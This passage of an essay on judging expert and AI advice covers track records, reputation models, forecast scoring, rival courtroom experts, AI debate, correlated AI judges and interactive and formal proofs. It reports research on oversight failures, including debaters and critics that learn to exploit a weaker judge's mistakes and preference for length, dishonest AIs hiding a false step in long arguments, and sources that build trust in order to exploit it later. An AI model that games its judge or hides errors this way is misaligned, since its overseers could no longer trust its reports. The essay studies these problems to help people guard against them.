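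He compares the novice to an expert who judges a field outside his own, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. A virologist who makes claims about the economic costs of a lockdown is unreliable because his training doesn't cover the question. A novice who decides which of two economists is biased has even less training.

According to Levy, people who use such evidence are really extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts the universities will believe a professor, and someone who trusts a rival institute will believe its fellows. Both have checked credentials, and checking more carefully wouldn't change the second person's mind.

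One reply, which *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) attributes to Elizabeth Anderson, is that anyone with internet access and basic research skills can reliably work out whom to believe about climate change. They can find out, for example, that people who deny climate change avoid peer review. A reviewer of Levy's article similarly suggested that real experts have long-standing connections through training and citation that unreliable dissenters lack. Levy agrees that lacking these connections exposes cranks. But he doubts that this test exposes sophisticated imitators, who can recruit people with real credentials and will say that mainstream journals shut them out.

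Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also draw on Hugo Mercier, who reviewed the psychological evidence and found that people weigh a speaker's past accuracy, access to information and incentives, and whether the majority agrees. This makes it hard to believe that novices are simply gullible, but it also fits Levy's view, since he thinks people on both sides of a dispute use these cues.

Levy seems right about long public disputes in which one side has the money and skill to imitate experts. His argument is weaker for new sources. He says that if checking track records could settle these disputes, "we'd already have used it by now". That may be true of climate change, but nobody has had time to test an AI system released last month. Some records also do not depend on prior trust. The Chinese officials watched the shadow themselves, so they did not have to trust either astronomer. A record the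 audience has seen for itself is harder to fake than the other kinds of evidence, but it still supports less than people tend to assume.

### How many successes are enough?

Suppose a source has answered n questions, all correctly. If its true failure rate were f, the chance of such a record would be (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on f is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, since any higher rate would make a perfect record even less likely. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

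After 300 successes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 per cent. The source may never fail, but a source that fails on one question in a hundred would still answer 300 without a mistake about one time in twenty.

A failure rate of 1 per cent is good enough for many purposes, but suppose that following correct advice gains the audience 10 and following wrong advice loses it 100,000. The source is then worth following only if it fails less than about once in 10,000 times. To be 95 per cent confident that it does, the audience needs 29,956 trials without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.9999ⁿ is no more than 0.05. The hospital board that can examine five recommendations a week would need 115 years. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. If the board's checks catch only half of all errors, it needs about 60,000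 trials without a detected failure.

These numbers depend on three assumptions. The first is that the new question is of the same kind as the old ones. If only three of the 300 questions concerned patients with earlier surgery, the record for those patients is three successes, which is consistent with a failure rate of 63 per cent.

The trials must also be independent. If the 300 answers came in 30 batches of ten, and each batch rested on a single calculation that made all ten right or all ten wrong, the audience has seen only 30 independent trials and the bound is nearly 10 per cent. AI developers may also replace a model every few months. Results from the old version are some evidence about the new one, but the audience cannot simply add the two counts.

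The last assumption is that the source behaves the same way when more is at stake, but a source with its own motives may not.

### Saving the lie for a large matter

The 3/n bound assumes that failures happen by chance, but a dishonest adviser can choose when to fail. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an audience that doesn't know a source's motives and can infer them only from its actions. The source benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that reputation. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies the idea to politics. An enemy has reason to behave like a friend because this gives him better opportunities later, and partnerships last until someone exploits the reputation they have built.

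An example much cruder than Sobel's models shows how this affects a track record. A dishonest financial adviser earns a fee of 1 each week. Every week there is a 2 per cent chance that his client will leave for her own reasons, so on average he can expect another 49 in fees. If he lies, she finds out and leaves. He will therefore lie only when it gains him more than 49.

Suppose a woman asks an adviser about small matters every week for 300 weeks. A lie would gain him 5 units each time, and he always gives her good advice. Then she asks whether to sell her house to a friend of his, and a lie would gain him 200. His record is good evidence that he is competent, but it is not evidence that he is honest, because a dishonest adviser waiting for a large gain would have given the same good advice as an honest one. If she thought at the start that there was a 30 per cent chance that he was dishonest,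 she should still think so now.

His reputation did protect her for those 300 weeks, because the fees he stood to lose were worth more to him than any lie. Sobel offers this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The client could make the protection last by splitting large decisions into smaller ones, or by paying more. At a fee of 2 a week, the adviser would profit from a lie only if it gained him more than 98. But a dishonest adviser is waiting for the bigger decisions that come with trust. The protection also disappears if he plans to retire next week.

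Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize later work similarly, saying that trust is typically built first and then destroyed by exploitation. In their own model, a spy leaves secret information unused for a while, so the target concludes that the spy knows nothing and begins to act more openly. A long period without harm may therefore mean either that a source is harmless or that it is waiting.

These models assume that the source has goals and plans ahead. Some people and companies fit that description, and a given AI system may or may not. Even a system that plans nothing may behave differently when a large decision looks unlike the small ones on which it built its record, so the audience still has a problem judging it by that record.

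### How to score a forecast

Counting successes works for answers that are simply right or wrong. Many advisers give probabilities instead, and a dry day does not prove a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain wrong. Such forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is calculated by squaring the difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) and averaging the results over all the questions, so lower scores are better.

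Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on Monday, 30 per cent on Tuesday and 90 per cent on Wednesday, and it rains only on Monday. Her three penalties are 0.2² = 0.04, 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.9² = 0.81, which average 0.31. Someone who said 50 per cent every day would have scored a better 0.25, because the forecaster's confident mistake on Wednesday outweighed her two good forecasts.

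The rule also rewards honesty. If she believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent and says so, she can expect a penalty of 0.21. If she says 100 per cent to sound more authoritative, she can expect a penalty of 0.30. But a score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. A forecaster in the Sahara can give a 1 per cent chance of rain every day and receive a penalty near zero, so we can compare forecasters fairly only if they answered the same questions.

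### How good are AI forecasters?

Forecasting is a good test for AI systems because nobody knows the answers in advance, so a model cannot have memorised them. Croesus took a similar precaution when he tested the oracles, by deciding what to cook only after his envoys had left.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that people with outstanding forecasting records still beat GPT-4.5, the best model on its ForecastBench test, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. Developers have released much stronger models since then. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems estimate the chances of events over the next few months. A system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and according to a 2026 report, an AI has won one of the cups outright.

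A win like that is good evidence that the AI forecasts better than the typical entrant. If 500 equally skilled forecasters entered, each would have a 1 in 500 chance of coming first. The win is much weaker evidence that the AI is better than the runner-up. Suppose one forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.10 in the long run and another 0.12, and that the gap between them on a single question typically varies by 0.15. Over 60 questions, the worse forecaster would still finish ahead about 15 per cent of the time. (Metaculus uses a different scoring rule, but luck matters there too.) If a company enters twenty versions of its system and publicises the best one, the win is weaker evidence still.

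Several good results in a row would remove most of these doubts. An audience could then reasonably defer to the AI on questions like those in the cup, which concern public events and have clear answers within months.

### Advice whose results come too late

Much important advice has none of those features. When a doctor tells a forty-year-old patient to take a drug for life, nobody can tell for decades whether the advice was good. By then the doctor will have retired. An AI system that gave the same advice would have gone out of use long before, so its record would become available only when people were asking a different system.

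One way round this is to score the doctor's predictions that can be checked sooner, such as what the drug will do to the patient's blood pressure in three months. This helps only if the early result is a good guide to the late one. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats of a kind associated with sudden death. A doctor who predicted only that effect would have scored very well, but a large American trial then found that patients given either of two of these drugs died more often than those given a placebo.

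Warnings are also hard to score, because people act on them. If an engineer says a dam will probably fail within a year and the owners reinforce it, the dam stands and his forecast counts as a miss. To score him fairly, we would need to know what would have happened if the owners had ignored him.

For disasters that must never happen, even a perfect scoring system is of little use. Suppose the true chance that a reactor will melt down in a given year is 1 in 10,000. One adviser gives that figure, and another says the chance is zero. In a year without a meltdown, the first gets a penalty of 0.00000001 and the second gets none, so the adviser who is wrong scores slightly better. If the reactor does melt down, their penalties are 0.9998 and 1. A logarithmic score punishes confident mistakes much more heavily and would separate the two advisers clearly, but only after a meltdown.

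## Can rival experts be set to check one another?

An audience that cannot wait for a track record can ask a second expert to look for mistakes in the first one's advice. Sennacherib kept his diviners apart, so none of them could correct another. Surgeons, engineers and AI systems can instead read and attack each other's reasons. The audience then has to judge only who argued better, which is how courts have worked for more than two centuries.

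Learned Hand, then a young lawyer and later one of America's most admired judges, objected to making juries choose between rival experts in *Historical and Practical Considerations Regarding Expert Testimony* (1901). A jury hears an expert, he argued, because its members lack the experience to answer some question themselves, and they would need that same experience to decide which of two contradictory experts is right. Hand wanted the court to appoint an expert or a board of experts, independent of both sides, to tell the jury which general truths of science applied. In a poisoning trial, for example, the board might say how much arsenic kills an adult, and the jury would decide whether the defendant had put it in the tea.

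This was partly a return to an older practice. English judges had once summoned skilled people to advise the court, but by Hand's day the parties chose the experts. The case usually cited as the landmark is *Folkes v Chadd* (1782), a dispute over whether an embankment had silted up a Norfolk harbour. Lord Mansfield ruled that the engineer John Smeaton, a witness for one side, could give the jury his opinion on the cause as well as the facts he had observed. A party that can call experts to give opinions can also shop for the opinion it wants. If nine engineers out of ten think an embankment harmless, the side that blames it can call the tenth, and the jury hears one expert on each side.

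Saks (2023) calls Hand's problem the "expert dilemma". The law has tools against misleading experts, including the oath and cross-examination, but he thinks falling back on a witness's "credibility" is more of an illusion than a solution. Cross-examination can reveal an expert's fee or something he said in an earlier case, but it is less effective at exposing a mistake that jurors can't follow.

### From the jury to the judge

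American courts tried to keep bad science away from juries altogether. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court in Washington rejected the results of William Marston's early lie detector, which was based on blood pressure (Schachtman Law, *The Lie Detector and Wonder Woman*). The court required a method to have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". A judge can apply that test without understanding the method, but it excludes sound methods that are new. It also admits an unsound method if everybody in its field believes in it, as it would have admitted phrenology if the court had asked only phrenologists.

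In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), two families blamed a morning sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court's ruling gave federal judges the harder job of evaluating an expert's method itself. They now had to consider whether the method could be tested and had been, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it went wrong, what standards governed its use and how widely scientists accepted it. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, feared that this would turn judges into amateur scientists.

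He had some reason to. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges. Most approved of the new role, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability or of error rates. In a 2000 experiment, the psychologists Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's study. Judges who read a version with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group, were about as willing to admit it as those who read the sound version.

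In 2008 Lora Levett and Kovera tested more directly whether rivals help, using mock jurors who heard a second expert criticise the first one's research. The jurors became more sceptical of the first expert whether or not the research was flawed, so the rival did not work as a check.

Mock jurors have less time and less at stake than real ones. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in more than 3,500 criminal trials how they would have decided, and the judges agreed with the jury 78 per cent of the time. Judges and juries disagreed no more often when the evidence was difficult. This suggests that jurors don't give up on hard cases, but it can't show that they decide those cases correctly, because a judge and a jury may make the same mistake.

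Hand's remedy has been available in federal courts since 1975, when Rule 706 gave judges a general power to appoint experts. They seldom use it. When the Federal Judicial Center surveyed them in the early 1990s, only about one in five had ever done so. The best-known case came in 1996, when Judge Sam Pointer, who was handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused connective tissue disease. The parties do not choose the members of such a panel, but the jury is no better able to check its conclusions. If the panel is wrong, the jury depends on the parties' experts to show the error, and then it has to choose between experts again.

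### A witness that nobody can cross-examine

AI output can reach a court without any expert, and the other side cannot cross-examine the program that produced it. Judge Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702, which sets the reliability standards for expert witnesses, applies to an AI system if a testifying expert relied on it. The rule does not clearly apply if a party submits the output directly, or through a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and does not know how it works.

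The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standards as an expert's testimony. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The American Association for Justice feared that the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried about the price of experts, whom richer litigants can more easily afford. Furman reports that a few commenters saw no problem yet, but many, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

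In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule and redrafted it. Under the new draft, a party that offers AI output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof of reliability. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests as such proof, which is close to Ortmann's view that scientists can rely on a well-tested system that nobody understands.

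The rule may never take effect. At expert panels in Boston on 15 October 2026, panelists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) said that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the rule more than three years away at the earliest.

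### A court for scientists

Governments face Hand's problem too, usually without a judge to run the hearing. In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory near Boston, proposed what became known as the science court. He wanted to separate the factual part of a public dispute, such as how much radiation a reactor releases, from the political part, such as whether to build it. Scientists committed to each side would argue about the facts. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the outcome and could follow the evidence better than a jury.

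In 1976 a presidential task force worked out a procedure in which each side would list the factual claims it relied on, and the other would accept or challenge each one. Judges would hear evidence and cross-examination on the claims still in dispute, then publish what they thought science had established and what it had not, without recommending a policy.

No government ever ran a full science court. Minnesota came closest in 1977, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land. Governor Rudy Perpich offered them a science court on the line's health effects, but the farmers also wanted to debate whether the state needed the line and who should have to live beside it, and the parties never agreed on terms. In the 1980s Kantrowitz tried a smaller version at Dartmouth College, where scientists who disagreed about missile defence looked for statements of fact that both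 sides could accept.

The farmers' refusal shows why the idea did not last. A side has no reason to take part if it expects to lose on the facts or cares mainly about something else. Facts and values are also hard to separate in a written verdict. Suppose studies of a power line can't rule out one extra case of leukaemia a year. "Nobody has shown that the line is dangerous" and "nobody has shown that the line is safe" are both accurate, and a court that published only one would be taking sides.

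### Churchill's two scientists

In 1942 the British government had rival scientists and a lay decision-maker. C. P. Snow, a novelist who had been a scientist and civil servant, made the story famous in his 1960 Harvard lectures, published as *Science and Government*. Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, was Winston Churchill's friend and scientific adviser. In March 1942 he sent Churchill a short paper about bombing German cities.

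In the calculation, a bomber would make about 14 flights before it was lost and carry about 3 tons each time, or roughly 40 tons in all. Surveys of bombed British cities suggested that one ton on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. Factories would deliver about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs hit built-up areas, those 200,000 tons would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. Germany's 58 largest towns had about 22 million inhabitants, a third of the population.

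Henry Tizard, who had overseen the scientific work behind Britain's radar defences, checked the figures. According to Snow, Tizard found the estimate of destruction five times too high, and the physicist Patrick Blackett independently found it six times too high. Churchill's government went ahead with the bombing, and Snow says a postwar survey showed the estimate was ten times too high. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey later estimated that bombing had made about 7.5 million Germans homeless by the end of the war, after the Allies had dropped far more than 200,000 tons.

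Historians dispute the role that Snow gave the paper. The Air Ministry had ordered attacks on city areas in February 1942, six weeks before Lindemann wrote it. Lindemann also knew of the bombers' failings, because he had prompted the 1941 inquiry which found that only a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. Tizard did not oppose bombing in general, but he doubted that it could be decisive on the scale and in the time Lindemann had assumed. The official historians, Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, still thought the paper did much to protect the bombing campaign when it was in trouble. Snow admired Tizard, and some of Snow's sharpest critics, such as R. V. Jones and Thomas Wilson, had worked with Lindemann, so readers who cannot check the competing claims must, like Churchill, decide whom to trust.

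Churchill couldn't judge the statistics, but he had known and trusted Lindemann for twenty years, and Tizard had no comparable access to him. The government also asked an outsider, the High Court judge John Singleton, to review what bombing might achieve. In May 1942 he reported that he doubted Germany could stand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing if Russia held out. Singleton, a lawyer, was guessing, but the scientists couldn't calculate this either.

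A layperson could have got further by asking which of the two sides' figures differed. If the factories delivered 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, and a quarter of the bombs hit built-up areas instead of half, the 200,000 tons would fall to 70,000. Churchill could have asked the ministry that built the aircraft about the first figure and the people who studied photographs of the damage about the second. But even with the right tonnage, he would still have had to judge whether homeless workers would stop working, and what else Britain could do to hurt Germany that year.

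### Two machines and a judge

AI debate is a procedure for pursuing a disagreement down to a point that a layperson can check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). It works as follows:

1. A person asks a question that she cannot answer reliably herself.
2. Two equally capable AI systems give opposite answers.
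3. They take turns to make short statements, and each can attack what the other has said.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The developer rewards the winner at the loser's expense and trains both on the result.

In their example, a woman asks where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. She might not have thought of her passport herself, but she can judge that exchange. The researchers hoped it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie, so that in the long run each system would do best by telling the truth.

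Using rival experts to check one another is easiest to justify when they disagree about a sum. Suppose two systems give different totals for 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. She asks both for the subtotals of the first and second halves. Because their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so she takes that half and repeats the question. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and she looks at it. She has done a few small additions and read only one of the 1,024 numbers. Doubling the length of the list would add only one round.

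Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result. If both debaters play optimally, a judge who works in polynomial time can use debate to settle any question in the class PSPACE. Polynomial time means that her work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes, such as who wins from a given position in many board games. With a written proof from a single adviser, the same judge could settle only the questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

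The proof assumes that both systems play perfectly, which could take more computing power than anyone will ever have. It also assumes that the judge always gets the last small step right, and that the question can be broken down into such steps. A question like "Will the Germans lose heart?" may not break down the way a sum does.

Later theoretical papers study how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show that the judge can decide any question in a class close to PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If a circuit with about a million logic gates can compute the answer, reading 23 bits of the debate is enough. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human judgement as an oracle, which gives one fixed answer to each question and which a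 protocol should consult as rarely as possible. Real judges are less dependable than an oracle, which is why the experiments matter.

### What happens with real judges?

The first large experiments withheld information from the judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges who read a debate chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent with no help. Weaker AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time with a debate and 48 per cent without. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But the debaters could quote the story, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real, so some of the gain came from giving the judges evidence they lacked.

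Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). They mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because half the consultants were told to argue for the wrong answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks where the judge couldn't see the text, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

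*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that handicap. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for what it believed. In the debate version, a critic then agreed or disagreed before a weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five pairs of models tested, debate improved a score that weighs right and wrong solutions equally by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, judges treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise, and they verified less once a critic had spoken. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit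 for less money.

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports five experiments with 507 people, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates on topics such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each judge chose between two statements before and after the debate, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. The table gives the percentage who chose the true statement.

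| Judges and procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, one adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| People, debate and a weighted group vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |

The gain in the first row is statistically significant, but roughly half of it could have come from judges who began to doubt their first answer and guessed, since people who start below 50 per cent on a question with two answers can improve by tossing a coin. After the debate, more than four in ten were still wrong. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in a sample like theirs. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be due to chance.

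None of these experiments trained the debaters against each other for long, though long training was central to the original proposal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained them for longer, using mathematics problems. When a model trained alone to satisfy a weaker AI judge, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, much as Wen and colleagues had found with hurried human judges. Adding a critic that attacked each solution largely prevented this. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the true answers, but accuracy then stayed near its peak. That stability is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

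In early runs, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think debate training probably leads critics to exploit the judge by default, and they admit that the limit may keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

### Arguments too long to refute

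A word limit also worsens what Beth Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after people playing the debaters kept running into it. A dishonest system can divide an easy question into a thousand hard steps, one of them false. The honest system may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the bad step, whereas in the sum, whichever system was right could always tell which half was wrong. If the judge checks one step at random, she has a 999 in 1,000 chance of finding nothing wrong. She can't reject every long argument in which the opponent fails to find an error, because some long arguments are correct.

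*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) replaces the critic with an estimator, who doesn't have to find the false step. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, gives each a probability, and Alice must pick one claim and say whether his figure for it is too high or too low. They then debate that claim in the same way. Suppose Bob gives each of the thousand steps a 99.7 per cent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 5 per cent (0.997 to the power of 1,000). Bob has expressed strong doubt about the conclusion without finding the error, and Alice can't easily show that he is wrong about any one step.

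By the same arithmetic, the whole argument would have a 90 per cent chance of being true if each step had a 99.99 per cent chance. The verdict therefore depends on a difference of about 0.3 percentage points per step, which no judge could detect. The protocol needs honest arguments that are stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not reverse the conclusion. There may be true claims for which nobody can find a stable argument, and an honest Alice could not win when defending them.

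### Three opinions or one?

An audience that can't follow a debate may prefer to ask several sources and go with the majority. If three sources are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time (all three are right 51.2 per cent of the time, and exactly two are right 38.4 per cent). If the three are copies of one source and always give the same answer, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single copy.

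For most groups of sources, the correlation between errors lies somewhere between 0, where their errors are unrelated, and 1, where they always err together. The table applies a standard statistical model, the beta-binomial, to three sources that are each right 80 per cent of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% |
| 0.5 | 81.6% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% |
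| 1 | 80.0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, more than four-fifths of the benefit is lost. Goldman's warning about counting how many people hold a view covers the extreme case, in which followers repeat whatever a guru says. Another opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when he is wrong.

David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that followers may still provide evidence, because they chose whom to follow. Suppose a careful follower choosing between two rival gurus picks the better one 70 per cent of the time. Her choice is then as good evidence as an independent opinion that is right 70 per cent of the time. Coady seems right about this, but her choice counts only once, as evidence about the guru, and not again each time she repeats one of his claims. Copies of an AI model add no evidence even on Coady's view, because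 they did not choose whom to follow.

Recent measurements suggest that AI judges are closer to copies than to independent experts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated that errors within juries drawn from a single model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on one test, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. When jurors' scores are simply averaged, the number of independent jurors that a jury is worth approaches a limit of one divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.7, a thousand jurors are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

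Other results point the same way. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries drawn from its five best small models, and the best jury scored 89.61 per cent, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. Debate among the models never scored higher than the strongest member alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one automated judge was confident and wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three more capable language models was the same wrong answer. In some of those cases, the judges may have agreed because they were right and the answer key was wrong.

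Discussion can also destroy experts' independence. When Carro and colleagues let AI judges deliberate in panels of the same model, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. An organisation that wants several opinions should therefore record each one before the sources see the others. It should also test the sources on questions whose answers it knows, because models from different companies may make the same errors.

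Even two independent sources can be useful, including when one is weaker. Suppose one source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors. On 1,000 questions they will agree about 620 times, and 560 of those answers, or 90 per cent, will be right. If the audience can check the other 380, it ends up with 940 right answers. Two copies of the better source would agree on all 1,000 questions, including the 200 they got wrong, so the audience would not know which answers to check.

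## Can the source be made to supply proof that is cheap to check?

Asking two sources and checking only their disagreements works if the audience can carry out those checks. For some questions, the source can make checking easier by supplying evidence that takes much less work to test than the answer took to find.

In 2020 researchers found the two prime factors of RSA-250, a 250-digit number. The search would have taken a single processor core roughly 2,700 years. Anyone who has the two factors can multiply them on a laptop in a fraction of a second, and so can check the result without trusting the researchers.

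Computer scientists call evidence that is quick to check a certificate. The class NP consists of the questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates, so one adviser can prove a "yes" to a judge in writing. For example, a source that says a clash-free timetable exists can produce it for anyone to check. "No" answers can be harder to prove, because a source that says no such timetable is possible may have no short evidence, only the fact that it tried every arrangement.

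### Testing a stronger source with a coin

An interactive proof can sometimes let an audience check advice that it couldn't check alone. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) traces the idea to 1985 work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, in which a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful prover that she doesn't trust. The verifier chooses her questions at random, so the prover cannot prepare for them.

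Suppose a source claims that two wiring diagrams are different, in the sense that no relabelling of the terminals turns one into the other. The first joins six terminals in a single ring, and the second joins them in two separate triangles. Both have six wires, with two at every terminal. Anybody can see the difference between diagrams this small, but with thousands of terminals it can be very hard to see, and nobody knows a short certificate that works for every such pair. The verifier can proceed as follows:

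1. She tosses a coin where the source can't see it, and picks the ring or the triangles accordingly.
2. She shuffles the labels and sends the source only the result, for example wires A–D, D–F, F–A, B–C, C–E and E–B.
3. The source says which diagram she started from.
4. She compares its answer with her coin.

Here the source can follow the wires from A to D to F and back to A, so it answers "triangles". If the two original diagrams had differed only in their labels, the source could not have worked out the coin toss from the shuffled copy, and it would have been right only half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

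Croesus also asked the oracles a question whose answer he already knew, but a correct answer didn't show that an oracle knew anything about Persia. In the coin test, by contrast, the source can keep answering correctly only if the claim being tested is true. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a verifier can use this kind of questioning to settle any question in PSPACE. She can therefore settle the same class of questions with one untrusted source as with two perfect debaters.

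Random questions are useful only if a false claim is likely to fail them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a conference organiser who checks a schedule against one requirement chosen at random. If the schedule has 200 requirements and breaks one, she would have to check 190 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the conflict, which is nearly as much work as checking them all.

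Other tests make a single error much easier to catch. Suppose a source multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and gets one of the million entries in the product wrong. A method devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds multiplies a random column of zeros and ones by the two original tables in turn and, separately, by the claimed product. If the product is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time. Each trial takes about 3 million multiplications, whereas computing the whole product in the ordinary way takes a billion.

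People also make mistakes when they check. If the verifier in the coin test misreads her notes 2 per cent of the time and rejects the claim at the first wrong answer, a true claim has only a 67 per cent chance of surviving 20 rounds. Cutting the test to ten rounds raises that chance to 82 per cent, and a false claim still passes only about once in 1,000 times. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks is safer than one big one, but they assume values for how reliably people check. In their simulations an AI played the verifier, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

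The source has to be good at proving its answers as well as finding them. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 tasks that ranged from certificates to interactive and formal proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 on average and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. On eight of the 40 interactive tasks, Sol identified the right method but still failed, often because it mishandled the exchange of messages or its tools. Newer models may do better, but until they do, an audience that insists on proof will reject some correct answers.

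### A program that checks every step

Mathematicians usually offer an argument in ordinary language, and another mathematician has to follow it. A formal proof is written in a language so strict that a computer can follow it instead. The best known of these languages is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even would involve the following:

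- a definition: a whole number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k
- a theorem statement: if a and b are even, then a + b is even
- a proof: if a = k + k and b = m + m, then a + b = (k + m) + (k + m)
- a kernel, which is a small program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and theorems it has already checked

Lean's kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, or add an assumption as a new axiom, but Lean can list both. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) says formal proofs are easy to check because every step has exactly one meaning and because the proof divides into pieces that can be checked separately, so nobody has to hold the whole argument in mind.

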